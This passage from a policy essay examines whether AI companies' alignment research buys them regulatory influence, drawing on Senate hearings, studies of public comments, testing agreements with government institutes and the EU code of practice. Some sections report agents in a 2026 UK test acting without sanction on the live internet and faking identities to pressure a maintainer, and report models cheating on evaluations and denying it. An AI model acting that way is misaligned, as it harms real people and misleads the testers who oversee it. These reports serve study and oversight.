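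Amodei gave alignment a lower priority. He put loss of control among the long-term risks, which he called abstract and distant, and suggested that Congress approach them indirectly by dealing with more imminent dangers first. He did want the mandatory tests to measure whether autonomous systems could escape control. The July transcript, another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records a more direct case for alignment from the two professors who testified beside him. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, named alignment as one of four factors that governments should address and asked for far more safety research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he had spent most of the past decade on the problem of keeping control of machines more powerful than people.

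Blumenthal seemed receptive to all three witnesses. He called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in Congress, and he wanted a new agency that would itself invest in research on countermeasures to out-of-control AI. Yet his first question, soon after Amodei's warning about biological attacks, was about the 2024 election. Amodei replied by describing Constitutional AI, and added that giving a model principles "doesn't mean the model will follow" them.

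Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, began by asking about ownership. Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment by Google, for a stake of at least 10%, sounded broadly correct, and Hawley asked why nobody had announced the deal at the time. Hawley feared that one, two or three corporations would control AI. Alignment research doesn't settle that worry, so a company can't expect such research to win over a legislator who shares his concern.

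Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, also treated the companies' voluntary safety work as a reason to write binding rules. He thanked the President for securing commitments from seven AI companies but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He then said that the promises from Anthropic, OpenAI and others on testing and transparency proved that such goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. Yew and Judge, by contrast, argue that voluntary safety work helps companies put off binding rules.

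### Who testifies, and whose ideas senators repeat

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Her own list of 21 witnesses gives a more mixed picture:

| How broadly one counts "technology industry" | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
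|---|---|---|
| Only people whom Leach labels simply as industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also people with a mixed label, such as academia and industry | 11 | 52% |
| Also people who formerly worked in the industry | 13 | 62% |

(Her text gives ten out of sixteen, which doesn't match the list.) The broader counts include Marcus and Bengio, who were among the companies' sharper critics. At the July hearing Bengio said that governments could stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, so a partly industrial label is a poor guide to what a witness wanted. No witness on the list is labeled as currently working in civil society, which is a better sign of imbalance.

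The list also shows that a company did not need an alignment programme to be invited. Of the eight witnesses who clearly represented industry, only Altman and Amodei ran companies known mainly for building frontier models. The others came from IBM, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA and three smaller firms, whose witnesses spoke about election deepfakes. These companies had expertise, products or size that interested the senators. For the last hearing, called "Insiders' Perspectives", the subcommittee invited former employees of Google and OpenAI. People can be invited for technical knowledge they gained inside a company, even when the company would prefer that they not testify.

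Leach focuses on how people at the hearings talked about AI. She sorted passages of testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI has enormous potential benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. She argues that these beliefs make stronger regulation look impossible or unpatriotic.

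Senators and company witnesses used similar language, but the transcripts are less clear about who influenced whom. For example, Leach pairs a remark by NVIDIA's chief scientist, that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the NVIDIA scientist at the third. In May, Blumenthal likewise talked about AI curing cancer before Altman spoke. Senators may well have picked up such ideas from companies elsewhere, but they didn't learn them from these witnesses.

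Leach also reads the senators as more passive than they were. She quotes Richard Durbin, the committee's chair, on AI's enormous potential, but omits that he immediately called the danger "profound, as well". She takes Blumenthal's doubt that anyone would pause AI development as a sign that he had given up on legislation to meaningfully shape it. But at the same hearing he proposed licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, independent testing, and legal limits on some uses.

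The July documents contain a better example of the process she describes. Amodei had written that one could roughly measure an AI system's power by multiplying the quantity of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal attributed the pace of AI to the same three factors, in the same order. He also said that some of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, perhaps less. Amodei had written two to three years, and had presented this as an extrapolation that assumed nobody added safeguards. So the company's analysis shaped the hearing before questioning began, though Blumenthal left out some of its caution.

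This is good evidence of agenda-setting, at least for one senator on one day. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, because the analysis the senator borrowed was about how fast AI was improving. Amodei had authority on that subject partly because he was among the first researchers to document the trend, while working at OpenAI.

### Who supplies evidence in public comments

Committees choose their witnesses, but anyone can send a written comment when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to test whether companies win influence by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else. If they do, business comments should contain the most citations, especially to the companies' own research.

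Tran and colleagues began with 208 search results from the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets. A docket is an agency's public file on a proposal or request. Each one had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The 40 dockets came from ten agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns, and reports or articles attached to comments, which left 2,664 comments.

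A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations, using a separate prompt for each of three forms: hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To test this, the researchers annotated 101 documents by hand. Depending on the type of citation text, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations they had marked, and 80% to 82% of what it extracted was correct. It did about equally well on universities' footnotes and companies' links, so these errors probably don't seriously distort the comparison.

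The researchers sorted sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. They also sorted commenters into six types and compared how much each type cited, using a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary a good deal. The model allowed for the length of each comment, for organisations that commented several times and for differences between dockets. For a typical organisation and docket, its estimates amount to this:

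expected citations = 4.01 × (ratio for the type of commenter) × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

The ratio for business is 1, so a business comment of typical length has about four citations. The estimates for the others were:

| Commenter | Ratio to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
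| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

A comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many expected citations, so a business would have to write roughly twice as much as a university to cite as many sources. The differences among the top four types of commenter were not statistically significant, but all four clearly cited more sources than businesses did.

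Businesses also relied heavily on websites. Tran and colleagues estimated that a business comment of typical length would cite 83% fewer research articles than websites, and 94% fewer legal sources than websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited research about as rarely as individual firms did, but cited legal sources at more than three times the firms' rate. Since these associations usually speak for companies, firms may be leaving legal arguments to them, and counting only firms' own comments understates what industry as a whole submits.

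Citing one's own work was common across all types of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited something their own organisation had produced. The 38 heaviest self-citers, about 5% of commenters, accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no type of commenter was reliably more likely than another to cite itself. If repeated self-citation can capture a regulator, some think tanks and universities are as well placed to do it as companies.

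For research articles alone, businesses cited their own work 117 times, or 15.6% of the research works they cited, compared with 40.3% for universities. Of these self-citations by businesses, 75 (64.1%) were to preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Preprints made up 48.6% of self-citations by civil society organisations and 38.5% of those by universities. Tran and colleagues present this result as exploratory and don't treat peer review as a measure of quality. Commenters of every type cited preprints, which made up 41.9% of all research citations. A company's high share of preprints could reflect either fast publication or a preference for avoiding peer review.

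Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", and suggest that this might be a form of information capture. Their figures for universities contradict the first claim. The 117 self-citations amount to only about one for every six of the 709 business comments, and the figures don't show how many of the cited papers were about safety. Businesses generally don't seem to use the comment process to present their research to officials.

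### What the citation counts leave open

These results weaken a simple account of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In formal comments on AI, universities and civil society groups supply more documented evidence per page than companies do, so a regulator who reads only the docket has plenty of sources outside the industry.

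But a company can influence officials through information without citing anything. It can simply write that its internal tests found no dangerous behaviour. Officials can't look that up, and if only the company has access to the model, the statement may influence them more than ten references to published papers. Tran and colleagues themselves suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or their own authority where others cite sources. Fewer citations are therefore evidence against information overload, but they don't rule out companies controlling which facts officials see.

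The business category is also very broad. The few frontier developers can have written only a small share of its 709 comments, so the average could describe Anthropic or Google poorly. The method also leaves out attachments, so if a developer attached a long technical report on its model to a short covering comment, the method would record a short comment with few citations.

Tran and colleagues split commenters into "issue advocates", who narrow officials' choices, and "honest brokers", who widen them. They place businesses in the first group and civil society organisations in the second, because civil society comments cite many kinds of source. Calling civil society organisations honest brokers seems generous, because an advocacy group can cite court cases, papers and news reports that all support the one policy it wants. The researchers did not record which policies a comment supported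 or how it used its sources. They acknowledge that their indicators measure a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence, and that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors.

It is unknown whether any of this changed a rule. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is no outcome to compare with the comments. Even when an agency cites a comment in a finished rule, the comment may not have changed the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly ones from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to build a record that would stand up in court. An agency that discusses a company's safety research at length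 in its final rule may therefore be defending a decision to reject the company's comments.

They also review evidence of industry influence. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules across federal agencies. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Safety research could supply both. But if businesses have more influence while citing less, as they do on AI, much of that influence must come from something other than documented evidence.

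### Interviews and news reports

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on AI policy in academia, government and civil society. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way industry influences US policy, 13 named advocacy, 10 named academic capture and nine named information management.

Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry could set the agenda by establishing default standards, measures and regulatory approaches, as well as by influencing which dangers officials consider. A company's safety framework could do all of these. If a legislator starts from the company's list of dangerous abilities and its tests for them, the company has settled much of the debate early, whether or not the list is good.

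Advocacy covers lobbying, private meetings and testimony. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In academic capture, which is less direct, companies steer research agendas or promote particular researchers, who may then influence officials. Alignment research could have this effect if companies fund outside scientists who later advise a government. Hearing transcripts and public comments might not show the connection.

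Fifteen experts named agenda-setting, so it is widely recognised, but their answers don't show how often it succeeds. They weren't a random sample, and people in the same small field tend to hear the same stories. Wei and colleagues didn't describe industry staff as part of the group, although a company's policy team would know best why it presents one result to Congress and not another. The interviews also predate the AI policy disputes of 2025 and 2026, and the balance between channels may have changed since.

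In the study from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, Abeba Birhane and six co-authors used news reports, which cover events that people in the field might forget or never hear about. They assembled two sets of articles. For the first, they drew 25 at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum, and used these to refine their list of methods of influence.

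The second set contained 75 Reuters articles. The researchers searched Google News for coverage in three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final EU AI Act negotiations, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, filtered the headlines by keyword, chose 181 relevant articles by hand and sampled the 75 from those. The keywords included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. A report on Anthropic could still be included if its headline contained a word such as "policy" or "regulation", but the method is weak for studying the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

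Two researchers independently coded each article, using a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to companies or own shares in them;
- market influence, such as using a dominant position to set standards;
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring or misinterpreting existing rules;
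- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or exaggerating what AI can do.

The coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They shared at least one mechanism for another 44 and none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements, settled on a common set of labels and dropped those they couldn't agree on. Informed readers therefore negotiated the final count of 249 instances. This is a legitimate way to interpret news reports, but another team might well arrive at a different number.

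The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared with each other but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. For the "revolving door" between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. People who study corporate influence naturally share stories about it, but Reuters can report only what its journalists learn, and lobbying often happens out of public view. The true frequency could be far from either figure.

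Influence over knowledge and debate was one of the two most common categories, along with elusion of law. This fits the interviewees' emphasis on agenda-setting. AIAL also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms and found at least one in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. The argument that companies can regulate themselves through pledges and codes of conduct was among the less common.

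That last result counts against the view that safety research is a main tool for weakening rules. If companies often told the public that their safety work made laws unnecessary, arguments for self-regulation should have been prominent. In this sample, arguments for lighter regulation relied much more on growth and competition, which a company can cite without an alignment team. Companies might still make the safety argument in private to technical officials, who could find it more persuasive than newspaper readers would.

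The taxonomy includes "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful. It has no category for a company that does serious safety research and gains influence from it. A coder would have to label such a case ethics washing, assign it to another form of influence or leave it out. The study is therefore better at detecting hollow claims about safety than at distinguishing them from sincere ones.

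### Following one finding through each method

A hypothetical case helps explain how these studies can all be right. A developer discovers that its new model conceals mistakes from users. The company briefs three officials in private, mentions the finding at a hearing, and later files a comment in which it asks for voluntary reporting and cites one of its own papers. The officials then decide against a mandatory rule.

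Tran and colleagues' method would record a business comment with a single self-citation but miss the briefing. Researchers who conducted interviews as Wei and colleagues did might hear about the briefing, perhaps from someone who disliked the outcome, and would count it as one more instance of information management. AIAL's coders would notice the case only if a journalist wrote about it, and might then label it a private meeting. A transcript would preserve the company's exact words and the legislators' first reaction, but probably not the conversation that changed someone's mind.

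The counts from these methods are therefore hard to add up or compare. Fifteen of 17 experts can name agenda-setting even though businesses cite few sources in their comments, because much of an agenda takes shape before an agency opens a docket. Where the methods overlap, they all indicate that companies influence how officials think about AI and have several ways of doing so that don't depend on publishing safety research.

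To tell whether the finding in the invented case helped the company, a researcher would need the officials' drafts from before and after the briefing. It would also help to know what happened when a company with no such research asked for the same thing. Freedom-of-information requests sometimes produce such records, and AIAL cites work on lobbying that used them. Without these records, the most useful cases are those where several drafts of a rule are public and outsiders can see who attended the meetings.

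## Testing agreements with government institutes

Governments announce their testing agreements, so even if the findings stay secret, outsiders can see which companies signed and when. They can use the dates to check whether the companies that did the most safety research were the first to work closely with government testers.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

In November 2023, Britain hosted the world's first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where developers and governments agreed on testing as a way to manage AI's risks. The same month, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still relies on companies to volunteer their models, and that only new legislation could change this.

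The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda aren't legally binding. The companies and the institute also planned joint research on evaluating models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute intended to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

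President Biden issued an executive order in 2023 directing companies to test their models and share the results with the government. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer, but the voluntary memoranda remained in place.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he kept voluntary agreements and made CAISI responsible for unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security.

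CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated the earlier deals to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan.

NIST's two announcements suggest that officials wanted to shift the focus from safety toward national security. The 2024 headline was about "AI safety research, testing and evaluation", and the announcement promised research on ways to mitigate safety risks. The 2026 headline was about "frontier AI national security testing", and the research promised was to assess what models can do and to "advance the state of AI security". The later wording leaves less room for alignment research, although the agreements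 themselves may allow more than a press release mentions.

### How the testing works

Before releasing a new model, a company gives CAISI access to it, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want to know what someone could do after getting past the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and some give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. The company can then change its product, but NIST describes these improvements as voluntary.

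The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second American process with different people in charge. The table compares this process, as the order describes it, with the British and American institutes' arrangements.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Before release, if the company agrees | Before and after release, if the company agrees | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, if the company agrees |
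| Who tests or decides | The institute's staff | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the process covers |
| Main dangers | Hacking and other misuse, and misbehaviour such as cheating | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| Who sees the results | The company, and sometimes the public | The company and government agencies, and sometimes the public | Agencies, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
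| Legal power to block release | None | None | None |

The order's 30-day period ends when the company shares the model with other trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. A company that releases a model in stages could therefore give the government access much more than a month before the public.

The last row describes the law, but officials have influenced releases without a legal veto. In the spring of 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer. In July 2026, CNBC reported that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and were deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases. A company that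 has or wants government contracts may still find such a request hard to refuse.

A company that signs a voluntary agreement may give up more than it agreed to, because officials learn from testing which models to worry about and can then put pressure on the company in other ways. Some critics of pre-release review fear that the administration will use it to punish models it considers "woke" or to extract favours, and Platformer wrote that some of that worry was warranted.

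### A British test and what followed

One British test from the summer of 2026 is unusually well documented because both the institute and the developer published analyses of it. The institute gave AI agents a "capture the flag" challenge, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It let them use the internet, as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

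On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute reviewed 122 runs of the challenge across several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

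Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, went wrong in this way. If the two counts cover the same set of runs, only one of the other 79 did. In one run, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, which Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty". The code never got into the project, and the institute found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

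These figures come from a single challenge under conditions that ordinary users wouldn't meet, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 misbehaves elsewhere. The institute also acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

Most of the changes that followed were to the institute's own procedures. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how it designs them. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic studied one of the nine transcripts in depth, looked at the other eight, and published its assessment on 23 October alongside an independent report by the institute.

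In signalling theory, a company's research into its own failures is the most credible kind, and this failure was embarrassing to describe in detail. But the institute had disclosed the incident on 4 August, so Anthropic couldn't have kept it secret. Officials would learn more about a company's character if it reported a failure nobody else knew about. The case does show that a testing agreement can lead a company to do alignment research it might not otherwise have done, at least on a small scale.

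### What each side gets

The most obvious benefit to a company is expert testing. A company's researchers know their own model well but may not know what an intelligence agency knows about hostile hackers or foreign weapons programmes. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can apply that knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

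American companies also gain an ally in CAISI, which Lutnick told to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The office that tests a company's models therefore opposes foreign rules the company may dislike, which raises concerns about regulatory capture. But Lutnick announced this role openly, and it covers American technology in general, so a company can benefit without doing any safety research.

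Testing agreements let officials see new models early. CAISI has tested unreleased state-of-the-art models, and NIST says the agreements help the government understand what AI can do and how the US compares with its competitors. Access to a model can also help an agency with its own work. According to Platformer, the NSA has used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products.

If its relationship with a developer ended, the British institute would lose much of its main work, while the developer would lose some expert advice and perhaps some public reassurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the institute's access as dependent on the goodwill of frontier labs. This reverses the dependence in the four-link chain, where companies need the goodwill of officials. Officials might therefore avoid embarrassing a developer for fear of losing its goodwill.

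The institute didn't appear timid in 2026. In July it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August it named two developers' models in its report on the runaway agents. An institute that put good relations first would probably have handled both findings more quietly. Still, outsiders can't tell how many other findings it chose not to publish.

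### Was safety research the price of entry?

The 2024 agreements fit the idea that safety research earns companies policy access. Anthropic and OpenAI, the first to sign, were both well known for alignment research, and NIST presented the agreements as collaborations on safety research.

Google DeepMind is the main difficulty for this explanation. It had also published alignment research for years, but its agreement came 20 months later, on the same day as xAI's, and xAI had published much less. If agreements had depended on research, DeepMind could have had one in 2024, and xAI would have struggled to get one in 2026. Microsoft also signed that day, though it is better known for selling software and computing power than for alignment work.

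The dates aren't conclusive, because an agreement needs two willing parties. DeepMind may have been absent in 2024 because it hesitated for legal or commercial reasons, not because officials turned it away. NIST also called the May agreements "expanded" collaborations, so some of these companies may already have been working with CAISI less formally. NIST's announcements don't include the text of the agreements, so it's unclear whether xAI accepted the same terms as Anthropic.

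The five companies all build or sell very powerful models. The May agreements came about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight. Officials had a new reason to examine every company's advanced models. Volunteering also made sense for the companies, because a government that gets what it wants from voluntary testing has less need for a law.

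Anthropic's position supports this explanation. Its agreement with CAISI was still in force in May, despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Platformer described some officials trying to phase out Anthropic's models while others tried to give agencies more access to them. Close ties to the company didn't guarantee favour at CAISI either. Officials reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days as the institute's director, although Axios did not report why.

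A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. NIST called the 2024 agreements the first of their kind, and companies that already did safety research may have been more willing to try them. Other companies could then join at less risk, having seen that testing didn't reveal trade secrets or delay releases. If so, safety research helped create the arrangement but didn't give the first two companies a lasting advantage over later ones.

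That would also weaken the incentive to do more research. Handing over a model for testing costs a company far less than years of alignment work. If both lead to the same agreement, a company that only wants the agreement will choose the cheaper one, as in the earlier example of the $10 million report.

### How much of the testing concerns alignment

American testing is mostly about national security. CAISI examines hacking and weapons risks, as well as foreign AI systems. Its mandate requires it to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Finding such hidden behaviour is a central problem in alignment research, but the mandate mentions it only in connection with foreign models. CAISI's recent work follows the same priorities. FedScoop reported in October 2026 that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had partnered with CAISI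 to publish a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

The June order moved American testing further from alignment. It assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build the hacking benchmark, and gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. The NSA has its own hackers and can judge a model's skill without relying much on what the developer has published. That should make information capture less likely. It also gives officials less reason to reward a company for research.

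The British institute's work on cheating gives security officials a practical reason to care about alignment. In an invented example, testers ask an agent to break into a server and retrieve a password, but the agent finds the password in a file the testers left behind. It gets full marks without breaking into anything, so the score overstates its skill. If a model held back during a test, the score would understate its skill. Even testers who care only about hacking can't trust a score unless they know whether the model made an honest attempt.

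Most of the five models in the British tests would not admit to cheating, according to Constantin, so asking a model whether it cheated isn't enough. CAISI has also encountered cheating, and NIST lists a post on the centre's research blog about cheating in evaluations of AI agents. Methods for detecting such behaviour would make security tests more reliable, so officials have a use for alignment research whatever they think of the company behind it. But they could get those methods from universities or develop them in government, so their need for the research won't necessarily create goodwill towards a company that does it.

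### The dispute over unpublished results

NIST's announcement in May 2026 did not break down CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations or state how often a test led a developer to change a model or postpone its release. The total therefore does not show how closely CAISI examined any one model or whether companies took its advice.

Some test results are public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and, in 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI needed no agreement with its developer and had no trade secrets to protect. As a result, the US government's assessment of a Chinese model may be easier to find than its assessment of an American one.

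Critics say that secret, voluntary testing lends companies a government's approval without real scrutiny. CAISI's agreements provide for evaluation but don't include a pass mark. A company could receive alarming results, release the model anyway and truthfully announce that government experts had examined it. Many people would assume that the model had passed.

The newer White House process is even harder to examine. According to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), officials said on 3 August that they had finished the voluntary framework, but they did not release the document, the measures they would use or a starting date. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models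 meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. She adds that the order has no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

Liu suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. She acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and resources, but it wouldn't require publishing anything dangerous. Her criticism concerns the process under the June order and applies less directly to CAISI's agreements, which allow evaluators from several agencies to take part.

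The institutes' statements answer part of the criticism. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, defended its work in May as "independent, rigorous measurement science" in the public interest, and NIST stressed that the agreements lead to voluntary improvements in products. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort. These statements reasonably describe what a body without legal powers can do, but they don't explain how the public should judge a test whose results stay private.

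Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed report on how testers got dangerous help from a model could teach others to do the same, and companies would be less willing to share unreleased models if rivals could read the results. These reasons apply less to summary figures. CAISI could publish how many serious problems it found in a year and how many the developers fixed before release, without identifying any weakness. Such figures would also show officials in other agencies which companies act on the findings, which is more informative than knowing which ones signed an agreement.

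### The agreements in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic left the British institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, when it tested Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The three models launched on 22 September were among those affected, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

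A senior official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic appeared to have complied. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

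The White House's policy is a better explanation for the Mythos 5.1 decision than the institute's August report, which had embarrassed Anthropic more than anyone. The policy covered OpenAI too and matches Anthropic's own account. The British institute had also paused its riskiest hacking tests, so in early September it could not have examined Mythos 5.1 as thoroughly as earlier models.

The administration soon reversed its decision. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with the British institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Washington made the decisions to stop and resume access, and neither company's research record seems to have affected their timing.

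The American agreements remain voluntary, like the safety accord that the White House announced with company executives in September (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). But on 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If officials enforce this, they will learn of some failures without relying on voluntary disclosure.

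Britain is developing common practices with the companies it tests. The institute announced on 12 October that it would draw on its three years of testing to help establish best practice, which "could later inform formal technical standards", and invited leading developers to take part. This is the clearest route from a testing agreement to influence over rules, because companies that help define good practice now may later see their own methods become part of a standard. They know a lot about what is feasible, but they also have an interest in a standard they already meet.

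Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want the institute to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it set requirements for independent British testing firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify. They also want it to do more research on verification and on tracing what AI agents do. This work would continue if a company or the White House cut off access again, and it would give the institute more expertise of its own for negotiations over standards.

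## The drafting and signing of the EU code of practice

Britain has only begun to turn shared testing practice into a possible standard, but the EU has already been through a similar exercise. Between September 2024 and July 2025, independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with help from companies, academics and campaigners, publishing three drafts before the final version. Outsiders can therefore compare what companies asked for with how the text changed, which they can't do for private briefings or testing agreements.

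### What the code does

The EU AI Act gives the providers of general-purpose AI models several duties but describes them in broad terms. The code spells out steps that a company can take to fulfil them. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe it as a way to ease compliance while other bodies develop technical standards. It has three chapters, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

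| Chapter | Who it concerns | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | A form documenting each model |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | A policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Safety and Security | Providers of the most advanced models | Management of "systemic risks", meaning the large-scale risks that such models create |

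Only a few companies need the safety chapter. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold small developers don't usually reach. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while other companies must find another way. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign should explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories "benefit from increased trust from the Commission" because they are open about what they do to comply.

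Regulatory goodwill toward signatories is official policy, and they also get some policy access through a taskforce they have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. But a company earns these benefits by signing and then following the code, whatever research it did beforehand, so a developer with a large alignment programme gets the same treatment as one that has just hired its first safety team if both follow the code.

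### Three drafts and a final text
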